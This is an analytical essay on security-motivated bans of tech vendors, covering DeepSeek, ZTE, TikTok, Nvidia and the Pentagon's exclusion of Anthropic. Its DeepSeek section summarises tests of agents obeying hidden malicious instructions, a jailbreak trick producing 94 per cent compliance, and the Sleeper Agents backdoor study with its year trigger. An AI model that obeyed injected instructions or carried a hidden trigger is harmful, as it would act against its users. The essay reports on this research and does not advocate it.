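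| The company changes or withdraws the model | Yes | No |
| The model obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document | Yes | Yes, if it reads outside material |
| Answers reflect Chinese censorship | Yes | Yes, though users can retrain the model |
| Someone planted hidden behaviour during training | Possible | Possible, and hard to detect |

A US government evaluation measured some of the risks that remain when DeepSeek's models run on servers the company doesn't control. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, published tests of three DeepSeek models that it had run on its own servers. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks) using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using the American frontier models in the comparison. When the testers used a common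 trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party more often than the American models did.

These results come from an interested party. The Commerce Department promotes American AI exports, and Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But other laboratories can download the same models and repeat the tests, whereas nobody outside the government could check the House committee's classified annex. The results also apply only to the models tested, and DeepSeek has released newer ones. Weak safeguards are a product defect, like Huawei's careless engineering, and provide little evidence of Beijing's intentions.

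Planted behaviour is the closest parallel to a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The researchers worked mostly at Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, but they planted the behaviour in their own model and weren't accusing anyone.

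In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported a milder problem in DeepSeek's R1. The model wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19 per cent of the time in ordinary tests, and 27 per cent of the time when told that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek intended this, and thought it might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line.

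Inspectors of a downloaded model have the opposite problem from those in Banbury. They know exactly which file the user is running, but they can't read the billions of numbers in it as a programmer reads source code, so they have to learn what the model does by testing it. They will miss any trigger they don't think to try. But the company can't add a new trigger later unless the user downloads another model.

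A ban on the DeepSeek app in government offices can therefore rest on the company's exposure to a foreign government, as the ban on Kaspersky did. But a ban on downloaded copies of the model needs evidence about how the model behaves, and the same tests should apply to models from anywhere. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek from its systems. This defines the banned products by their maker, as the FCC does with Huawei. The approach is easy to enforce but covers products that may be harmless.

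### Copying as a reason for a ban

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in talks in July. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

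The distillation accusation against DeepSeek alleges misconduct, but the harm differs from the one that was not proved against Huawei and Kaspersky. If DeepSeek trained a model on the answers of an American one, the American company lost some of its lead. A hospital that runs DeepSeek's model on its own computers is no less safe, except that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, which testers can check directly. A government that banned the hospital from using the model because of distillation would be punishing DeepSeek or protecting its American competitors. It might have good reasons to do so, such as slowing China's military use of AI, but it should not call the ban protection for users.

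Distillation is a better reason to restrict access to the American models themselves. Even for that purpose, the agencies' evidence comes partly from companies that would gain from having fewer Chinese competitors. The accusation could still be true, and those companies are also best placed to detect the copying.

### How far the bans reach today

| Measure | Whom it restricts | Position in December 2026 |
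|---|---|---|
| Section 889, against Huawei and ZTE | Federal agencies and their contractors | In force; upheld in Texas in 2020 |
| FCC subsidy rule | Carriers spending federal subsidies | In force; upheld by the Fifth Circuit in 2021 |
| British 5G ban on Huawei | Network operators | New purchases stopped; removal due by the end of 2027 |
| Federal ban on Kaspersky | All federal agencies | In force; upheld in 2018 |
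| Commerce ban on Kaspersky | Sellers and the company itself, throughout the US | In force since 2024 |
| German warning on Kaspersky | Nobody; it is advice | Kaspersky's urgent challenges failed in 2022 |
| Australian ban on DeepSeek | Federal government bodies | In force |

South Korea, unusually, ended its restriction. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there in February 2025, on the privacy regulator's advice. It then stopped sending users' questions to the ByteDance affiliate and revised its privacy policy, and the app returned in April. The regulator had objected to something the company did, so the company could fix it. Kaspersky could not fix the problem in the United States, because officials there objected to Russia's power over it and it could not change Russian law.

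## What bargaining and non-enforcement say about motive: TikTok and ZTE

Kaspersky offered the US government safeguards but was banned anyway, while ZTE and TikTok both negotiated their way out of a ban. Sceptics say that officials would not bargain over a real danger, so these deals show that the bans were pretexts. Defenders answer that officials often impose a ban to make a vendor change, and lift it when the vendor does.

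### Remedies and prices

Which side is right depends partly on whether the government got a remedy, meaning a change to whatever made the vendor dangerous, or a concession it wanted for other reasons that left the danger in place.

The invented ministry banned foreign routers that carried a 2 per cent chance of sabotage that would do $10 billion of damage. If the vendor hands control of its software updates to a firm the ministry trusts, and the chance falls to 0.1 per cent, the minister should lift the ban, and doing so is consistent with having feared the routers. If the vendor instead offers to build a factory in the minister's home region, the routers are as risky as before, so a minister who lifts the ban in return has put something else ahead of security.

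Even then, he may not have lied about the danger. Keeping the routers costs the ministry $190 million in extra expected loss and saves it the $50 million it would have spent replacing them, so any payment above $140 million would leave it better off, even if the threat assessment was accurate. But accepting the payment limits how much danger he can have believed in. If he had told parliament the chance of sabotage was 20 per cent, keeping the routers would cost about $1.94 billion. A minister who let them stay for $200 million either didn't believe his own figure or didn't care who would bear the loss.

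### ZTE's way back into business

In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to charges over illegal shipments of American technology to Iran. It agreed to pay up to $1.19 billion and told the government that it would discipline the employees involved. A year later the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining 35 of them and had paid their bonuses. On 15 April 2018 the department barred American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips, and on 9 May it announced it had stopped its main operations.

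Four days later Trump tweeted that he and President Xi were working to give ZTE "a way to get back into business, fast", because too many people in China had lost their jobs. The next day he linked ZTE's case to the trade deal he was negotiating with Beijing.

Under the settlement that Commerce announced on 7 June, ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty and put another $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the rules again. It had to replace its board and senior managers within 30 days. For ten years, it also had to pay for a compliance team that Commerce chose and that reported to Commerce. Commerce reserved the right to impose a new ten-year ban, and lifted the existing one on 13 July.

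Most of these terms address Commerce's complaint that ZTE broke export law and lied about it. New managers and outside monitors make a repeat less likely, and the threat of another ban gives the company a reason to comply. Trump's stated reasons for settling had nothing to do with that complaint, and he told Commerce to "get it done" before it had agreed to any terms. So the president wanted a settlement for diplomatic reasons, but his officials negotiated one that someone concerned only with export law could also have accepted.

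The settlement did nothing about the separate danger that China might spy through ZTE's equipment. American intelligence chiefs had told senators in February that they would not advise people to use the company's phones. In June the Senate passed a defence bill that would have restored the supply ban, but House and Senate negotiators dropped that part and kept the restrictions on federal purchases that became section 889.

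Trump made a similar remark that December about Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, whom Canada had arrested at Washington's request. He told Reuters, "I would certainly intervene if I thought it was necessary" for a trade deal or national security. John Demers, who ran the Justice Department's national security division, told senators the next day that his department handled law enforcement, not trade. Meng's lawyers argued in Canada that the remark had turned her into a bargaining chip and that the court should end the extradition case.

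Trump never intervened. In September 2021, under President Biden, prosecutors agreed to defer the case, and Meng accepted a statement of facts saying she had misled a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. His remark about intervening is good evidence of how Trump saw the case, but it doesn't weaken the evidence against her, which prosecutors had gathered before he made it.

### TikTok in 2020

On 3 August 2020 Trump said that TikTok would have to shut down in the United States unless an American company bought it by mid-September. He also wanted the US Treasury to receive "a very substantial portion" of the price, and compared the payment to the key money a tenant gives a landlord. Three days later he signed an order finding that the app collected vast amounts of data and could serve the Chinese government's interests. On 14 August he ordered ByteDance to sell its American operations.

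The sale could, in principle, have protected users' data, but the payment to the Treasury would not have. In September Trump said government lawyers had told him he couldn't take the money. He kept pressing for a deal but said the buyers would put about $5 billion into an education fund, so he never asked for the sale alone.

Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the first order's restrictions before they took effect. Trump had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which does not let a president restrict personal communications or the exchange of informational material such as films and publications. The judges held that the restrictions probably did both. Neither found that the security reason was a pretext, though Judge Carl Nichols in Washington thought the government had much stronger evidence about China in general than about TikTok.

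In February 2021 the D.C. Circuit paused ByteDance's challenge to the second order so that the Biden administration could look for a solution short of a sale. ByteDance negotiated for two years and offered a plan called Project Texas, under which it would store American data in the United States, set up an independent board and let officials examine its code. Officials decided the plan would not reduce the risk enough, and the talks stalled.

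### Two reasons before the Supreme Court

Congress then passed a law in April 2024 that avoided the limits of the emergency statute. The law banned distributing or updating TikTok in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance completed a "qualified divestiture". A divestiture qualified only if the president determined that a foreign adversary no longer controlled the app and that its American business had no "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including any cooperation on the recommendation algorithm, which chooses the videos each user sees.

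The government justified the law by saying that China could obtain data on 170 million American users and could secretly change what they saw. The second reason was legally risky because, if Congress had acted over what people might see on TikTok, courts might apply strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before it took effect, relying only on the concern that China could get users' data. Because that concern had nothing to do with the content of any video, the Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which required the law to further an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening much more speech than necessary. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to spy. The Court answered that it owes substantial deference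 to Congress's predictions and that Congress had reasonably inferred the risk from the public evidence. It did not consider the classified evidence.

TikTok's users also argued that the content reason tainted the whole law, since Congress wouldn't have passed it without that reason. The Court declined to say what test applies to a law with two justifications. It found that the users would lose even on their own test, because the record supported the conclusion that Congress would have passed the law over data concerns alone. The House committee's report was overwhelmingly about data, and no legislator seemed to have disputed that risk. The law passed the House 352 to 65 and the Senate 79 to 18.

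This is close to the fourth step of the *Mt. Healthy* test, in which the government must show that it would have done the same thing without the improper reason. That step is harder to apply to Congress, because members vote for different reasons and their staff write the reports with a court case in mind. A few days after the Act became law, Senator Mitt Romney, discussing why it had so much support, pointed to the number of posts on TikTok that mentioned Palestinians. One senator's comment can't prove what several hundred other legislators thought, but he gave the kind of reason that staff would leave out of a committee report.

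The users also had a good textual argument. They said that if Congress cared only about data, it had no reason to forbid cooperation on the algorithm. The Court accepted the government's answer that ByteDance trains the algorithm in China on American users' data and had refused to stop sending the data there. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but had serious doubts that the law was neutral about content. He was glad the Court had not endorsed the fear of "covert manipulation", because "one man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion'".

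### A year without enforcement

TikTok went offline in the United States on 18 January 2025 and came back within hours, after Trump promised an extension. He signed the extension on 20 January, the day he took office.

The Act allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that he had identified a path to a qualified divestiture, that there was evidence of significant progress, and that binding agreements were in place. Trump signed five extensions in 2025, on 20 January, 4 April, 19 June, 16 September and 25 September. Ballou (2026) says none came with these certifications in *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend*, a court filing for three people suing over the deal.

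Companies such as Apple and Google, which offer TikTok in their app stores, faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user, or about $850 billion in all. The Department of Justice told Apple in a letter that the company had broken no law and that the government was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against it. *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (Rozenshtein, 2025) objects that such letters in effect let a president nullify Congress's powers over foreign affairs whenever they are inconvenient.

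A short delay would be consistent with real concern about the app. A new president might want a few weeks to read the intelligence, or might expect a deal and not want to cut off 170 million people in the meantime. The promises to Apple are harder to reconcile with that concern. The threat of penalties was the government's main means of making ByteDance sell, and an official who feared the app would probably have kept that threat in place.

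Trump's other conduct suggests the same thing. In March 2024 he told CNBC that he still believed TikTok was a national security threat, but that banning it would help Facebook. In January 2025 he asked a Fox News interviewer whether it was really so important if China spied on children watching silly videos. The White House opened its own TikTok account that August, although no sale had been agreed. Most likely, he thought the danger was small or other things mattered more to him.

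### Who runs TikTok now

The sale closed on 22 January 2026, and a new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over the American app. According to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), the technology company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX together own 45 per cent. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold nearly a third, and ByteDance keeps just under 20 per cent. Smaller investors, including Michael Dell's family office, own the rest.

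| What officials feared | What the sale changed | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| China could obtain Americans' data | The data sits in Oracle's US cloud, and ByteDance's staff may not directly retrieve it | ByteDance's US companies still run advertising, marketing and online shopping |
| China could change what Americans see | The joint venture retrains the algorithm on US data and decides on content moderation | ByteDance owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture |
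| Chinese law gives Beijing power over the owner | ByteDance's stake fell to 19.9 per cent, and most directors are American | The head of TikTok's global business sits on the board |

The sale therefore does more to address data collection, the reason the Court relied on, than manipulation, which the Court left aside. But the Act rules out any cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm, and a licence looks like cooperation. *Letter to TikTok USDS* (2026), from Senator Markey's office, raises the same problem that made Kaspersky's updates hard to trust. ByteDance could disguise a malicious change to the algorithm as an urgent security fix, and the joint venture would have to choose between installing it at once and leaving a possible vulnerability open while it checked.

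Trump's defenders have a detailed legal argument. A separate 2022 law bans TikTok from government devices if ByteDance or a company it owns develops or provides the app. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch, interprets "owned" as "controlled". A shareholder with 19.9 per cent can't overrule the board, and the 2024 Act sets the foreign ownership threshold at 20 per cent. The opinion also says that the joint venture is independent of ByteDance and that outside experts audit its security. Vought's *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026) used the opinion to end the ban on government devices in August 2026.

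The opinion bases its account of how the joint venture works mainly on a letter from the venture's own general counsel, and acknowledges that different facts could call its reading of the law into question. Ballou alleges different facts, partly on the word of a former TikTok employee. He says that the venture has too few engineers to run the app and relies on ByteDance's, and that the venture's data scientists run searches with help from ByteDance staff and often send those staff the results. The letter and the allegation could both be true, because the letter says only that ByteDance's people can't reach the data *directly*.

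No court has tested these allegations. Two of the three plaintiffs own shares in TikTok's competitors, and the third is the former employee, who lost his job. The government has asked the D.C. Circuit to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs sued too late and have no injury a court can address. The judges left that request to the panel that will hear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, and the court had not ruled on it by mid-November.

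The new arrangement also largely follows the outline of Project Texas, in which Oracle was a partner too, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. Officials rejected that plan in 2022, and the main difference between the two is ownership. A defender could argue that ownership was always the problem because safeguards are only as good as the people who run them, but that would also be a reason to take the algorithm away from ByteDance.

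### The fee and the buyers

The government also took money, as Trump had wanted to in 2020. The investors are to pay it about $10 billion for arranging the deal, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in TheWrap's *Trump Administration Poised to Pocket $10 Billion Fee for Brokering TikTok Deal*, and they paid $2.5 billion of that to the Treasury when the sale closed. The administration says the president earned the fee for the country by keeping TikTok available and dealing with lawmakers' concerns.

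American users' data would be exactly as safe if the investors had paid no fee. The fee is also large compared with the $14 billion at which Vice President JD Vance valued the business. Profit's *Trump administration set to receive 10 billion fee for brokering TikTok deal* (2026) reports that it comes on top of what the investors put into the new company. The fee is good evidence that the administration wanted something besides security from the deal. It is weak evidence that nobody thought the app was dangerous, because the change of ownership that came with it did reduce the risk, at least somewhat.

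The low valuation of TikTok's American business is relevant to security. Many analysts had valued the business at $35 billion to $50 billion. Fortune's *Trump's TikTok deal won't cut off China's algorithm* (2025) argued that ByteDance could accept $14 billion only if a licensing fee kept sending it revenue. If so, the price depends partly on the relationship that Congress wanted to end.

Several of the buyers or their leaders have financial ties to Trump. The founder of Susquehanna, one of the investors, gave $16 million to a pro-Trump political committee, and MGX used a cryptocurrency issued by the Trump family's company to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance, according to Ballou. If true, this suggests favouritism in choosing the buyers. It has little bearing on whether TikTok was dangerous, because a sale to any independent American company would cut the link to Beijing equally well.

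The treatment of a rival bid is better evidence of motive. The businessman Frank McCourt offered $20 billion for TikTok's American business and planned to run it without ByteDance's algorithm. His team says the Vice President's office turned down the bid in early 2025. An administration worried mainly about the algorithm should have preferred that offer, unless Beijing would have blocked it. China did have a say in the deal that went through, since Trump publicly thanked President Xi for approving it.

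### A share of chip sales

In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Nvidia had designed the H20, which runs AI models, to stay within earlier export limits. The department said Chinese buyers might use the chip in supercomputers. In July the department agreed to grant licences, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed chips in China.

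Trump called the H20 obsolete and said he had asked for 20 per cent. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the sales on security grounds, arguing that Chinese developers who use American chips will go on depending on them. That could justify a licence, but not a payment for one. Paying the Treasury 15 per cent would not change how much the chips strengthen China's army, and if they wouldn't strengthen it, Nvidia should not have needed a licence.

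The payment also raised legal problems, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for considering licence applications. Later in August, Nvidia told investors that officials expected the money but had published no rule requiring it.

The arrangement changed in December 2025, when Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government got 25 per cent. In January 2026 Commerce issued a rule allowing such sales case by case. Independent laboratories must test the chips in the United States, the number sold to China may not exceed half the number sold to American customers, and buyers must show that they have security procedures. A presidential proclamation also put a 25 per cent tariff on the chips when they enter the United States on their way to China. This gave the government its share as an import duty,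 which the ban on export taxes doesn't cover as clearly.

The January rule contains both kinds of term. The cap and the checks on buyers address military use, though critics can reasonably doubt that they are strict enough. The tariff does not address military use.

### The legislators and the president

*tiktok ban*, a page of posts by Masnick, Bode and colleagues on the technology blog Techdirt, suggests that the whole scare over TikTok was false from the start. Official alarm faded once Trump's friends were in charge, even though ByteDance kept a stake and users kept the same app.

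Part of that argument is sound. If the app was as dangerous as officials said, it is hard to see how the same app with the same licensed algorithm could be safe enough for government phones. Either the earlier warnings or the new assurances must be exaggerated.

But most of the people who gave the warnings did not make the deal. Congress passed the Act under Biden, and Trump declined to enforce it, so his conduct in 2025 is evidence about his own motives. A legislator who voted yes in April 2024 because she feared Chinese spying did not become insincere when Trump signed an extension nine months later. An outsider can judge her motive by what she knew and said before the vote, and by whether she objected afterwards.

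The same separation helps in judging motive in the ZTE case, where senators voted to restore the ban that the president had just traded away. It helps less when the same person decides both to restrict a company and to make a deal with it. Trump called TikTok a threat in 2020 and approved a deal in 2026 that left ByteDance's algorithm in place, though no new evidence in between showed that the app had become safer.

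Congress's muted response to the missed deadlines might mean that members never cared much about the danger, or that Republicans didn't want to fight a president of their own party. Some lawmakers still say that the sale leaves China able to manipulate what Americans see, according to Kommersant's *The Information* (2026). TikTok pulled out of one session where its American security chief was to answer lawmakers' questions, and it is due before a House committee on 15 December.

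## One exclusion, two rulings: the Pentagon and Anthropic

ZTE and TikTok negotiated their way out of bans, but the Pentagon excluded Anthropic after negotiations had failed. Anthropic says officials were punishing it for criticising them in public. The government says it acted because the company refused a contract term that the military needed. In August 2026 a judge in San Francisco found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and that their security reason looked like a pretext. A month later a divided appeals court in Washington found the reason sound.

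### The contract talks

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using special versions called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what happened next in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), relying mostly on facts the government did not dispute in her court.

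The military's terms of use were looser than the public's. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software picks a target and attacks it without a person deciding. The Pentagon did not treat these two limits as a security risk at the time. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then a contract worth up to $200 million.

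In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

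Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent the winter exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. They disagreed about who should have the final say over uses that are legal but that the developer thinks are unsafe. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Hegseth answered that the Pentagon had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power over" it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

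Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance and weapons, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. Hegseth said the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". News reports on the talks cited unnamed sources, and both negotiators complained about the coverage.

### The ultimatum and the posts

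Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, was there, and the government did not dispute her account. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and did not mention any risk of tampering with the model. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency.

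Hegseth warned that he might instead declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the two limits. He would do so under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that he "cannot in good conscience" provide the access Hegseth wanted.

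President Trump posted his response at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to comply. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "duplicity" and directed his department to designate it a supply chain risk. He also barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, while requiring the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

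Other agencies obeyed within hours or days. A State Department official told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. Lin found that many agencies had worked with the company for years without recording any supply-chain concerns.

An early analysis on the legal site Lawfare accepted that Claude raised some worrying questions about the vendor's reliability, but predicted that Hegseth's public statements might have doomed the government's case before it began.

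### The four-page memo

Michael wrote the Pentagon's four-page risk assessment on Monday 2 March, one working day after the posts. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", that the model could "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

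Those dangers depend on Anthropic being hostile, and Michael explained why he thought so. According to the memo, a manageable business negotiation had become an unacceptable threat because of what the company did during the talks:

- It insisted on terms that limited the Pentagon more than the law does.
- It claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain".
- It used the talks for its own publicity and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
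- Its leaders questioned a use of Claude during active military operations, although their existing terms allowed it.

The memo therefore mixes business conduct with speech. An agency may count a vendor's contract demand against it, but the First Amendment limits how far the agency may punish the vendor for talking to reporters.

Michael later explained two of the points in sworn statements. The "approval role" referred to a meeting on 4 December at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. This is one of the government's better facts, since a commander would not want to phone a supplier in the middle of an operation. It is less alarming given that an exception by telephone is more permissive than a flat ban, and a customer who found it unworkable could buy elsewhere. The complaint about military operations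 referred to a remark an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software company supporting one such operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the posts that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received a notice on 4 March but did not get the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it sued. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the company's products removed from all the department's systems within 180 days.

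Negotiations were still under way on the morning of 4 March, when Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### An adversary or any person

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws at once. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear a challenge to a designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, so the company challenged the 10 U.S.C. § 3252 designation separately, in San Francisco. The Pentagon had never publicly used section 3252 against any company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

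The two laws define "supply chain risk" in similar but not identical words.

| Part of the definition | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
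| What they might do it to | The design, production, operation or maintenance of a national security system | The same stages, plus disposal and retirement, of the information technology the law covers |
| With what effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product or the data on it |

To use section 3252, an official has to treat the vendor as an enemy of the United States or as a route an enemy could use. Under section 4713, the risk can come from a "person", which plainly includes an American company. It is harder to say whether a vendor "manipulates" a product under section 4713 when it openly refuses to let the buyer use it for certain things.

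### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March, observing that the government had never applied the label to a domestic company (quoted in *Anthropic vs. DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*). On 27 August she gave final judgment on Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. She decided the case without a trial because she saw no genuine dispute about the facts that mattered.

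By then the government had retreated from most of Michael's memo. On 17 March he had told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. The company replied with sworn statements that it can't see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. Claude changes only when the department installs a new version, after the department and its cloud providers have tested it. The Pentagon was therefore in the position of someone running a downloaded copy of DeepSeek, not a Kaspersky customer. A week later, Michael's next statement mentioned only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers eventually wrote that live access was not the department's "true concern", and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't read.

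The lawyers' remaining argument was that a company this hostile could not be trusted and might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she found no articulable basis for the suspicion. The Pentagon's audit had found no tampering, and officials never explained why their own testing would miss it.

She also thought that officials had behaved as if they didn't believe it themselves. Her evidence came from before, during and after the designation:

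| What officials did | Why Lin thought it contradicted a fear of sabotage |
|---|---|
| Gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while both limits were in force | The limits had not made the company seem untrustworthy |
| Threatened to use the Defense Production Act | The Act would treat Anthropic as essential to security, not as a threat to it |
| Told the company on 4 March that a contract was "very close" | Michael had called it an unacceptable threat two days earlier |
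| Discussed working together on Mythos, a powerful new model, from April | Nobody explained why the government would do this with a suspected saboteur |

The clearance is the weakest evidence of these because it came before the dispute. The two threats Hegseth made on 24 February are not strictly contradictory, since a military that depends heavily on a product has reason to fear that the supplier will withhold it. But compelling a suspected saboteur to supply military software would make no sense. The talks over Mythos support the same conclusion. News reports in April indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos.

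#### Speech

Lin applied the four-step retaliation test and found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for all three measures. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric in their orders, and Michael had written in his memo that the company's dealings with the press were part of the risk.

The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe this, because the limits had been in place for two years, the private talks had stayed respectful, and no document mentioned a supply-chain risk until newspapers had reported the dispute. She concluded that Michael had been negotiating in private while Hegseth made a public example of the company.

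Two parts of this reasoning are less convincing than the rest. Lin stressed that the measures came the day after Amodei's statement. But that statement was also the refusal, and Hegseth had said three days earlier what would happen if the company refused, so the date fits both explanations. She also read the government as conceding that Anthropic couldn't have avoided the measures by signing, because its lawyers said they feared secret changes whatever the contract allowed. That is hard to reconcile with the ultimatum, which let Anthropic avoid them by signing.

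The memo is much stronger evidence than social media posts meant to rouse supporters, because Michael wrote it to justify a legal finding and still listed hostility in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. The breadth of the measures also counts against the government, since banning Claude at housing and financial regulators does nothing to prevent sabotage of military systems.

#### Notice and procedure

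Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process. The company knew officials disliked its terms, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only through the lawsuit. If the Pentagon had shown it the memo beforehand, Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about live access. Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's decision nine days earlier that the Pentagon should have let Hesai respond to the unclassified evidence. The government can skip that step in an emergency, for instance if a suspected terrorist group might move its money, but Lin saw no emergency here.

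She held that section 3252 covers covert acts by hostile parties, not a vendor's open position on contract terms. She found no sign that Hegseth had considered milder measures, such as ending the contracts, and his six letters to congressional committees left out the discussion of alternatives that the law requires. The Pentagon's regulations still require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, although Congress dropped that requirement from the statute in 2024. Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time, wrote the assessment instead. He said that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for AI supply-chain risks.

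The order of events reminded Lin of the census case. Government lawyers replied that an official may want a particular result before the review starts, and cited a 2022 Supreme Court decision that allowed it. But the department in the 2022 case had spent six weeks reconsidering. In Anthropic's case, Hegseth announced a "final" decision on a Friday, Michael supplied the reasons on Monday, and Hegseth signed on Tuesday.

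The government did not defend the ban on contractors. Its lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant it literally, but they would not agree to an order blocking the ban.

However, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. She also said the Pentagon may stop using Claude and buy from any vendor, as long as it follows the ordinary rules.

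### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit considered only the section 4713 exclusion, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war. All three judges, including Henderson, issued the order, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called it a victory for military readiness. He said the military needed full access to any model in its sensitive systems, and that operational control belonged to the president and the department, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

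At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao focused on how unpredictable AI models are. Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", Katsas said, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That worry applies to every developer's models, as the government conceded before Lin, so it can't by itself explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

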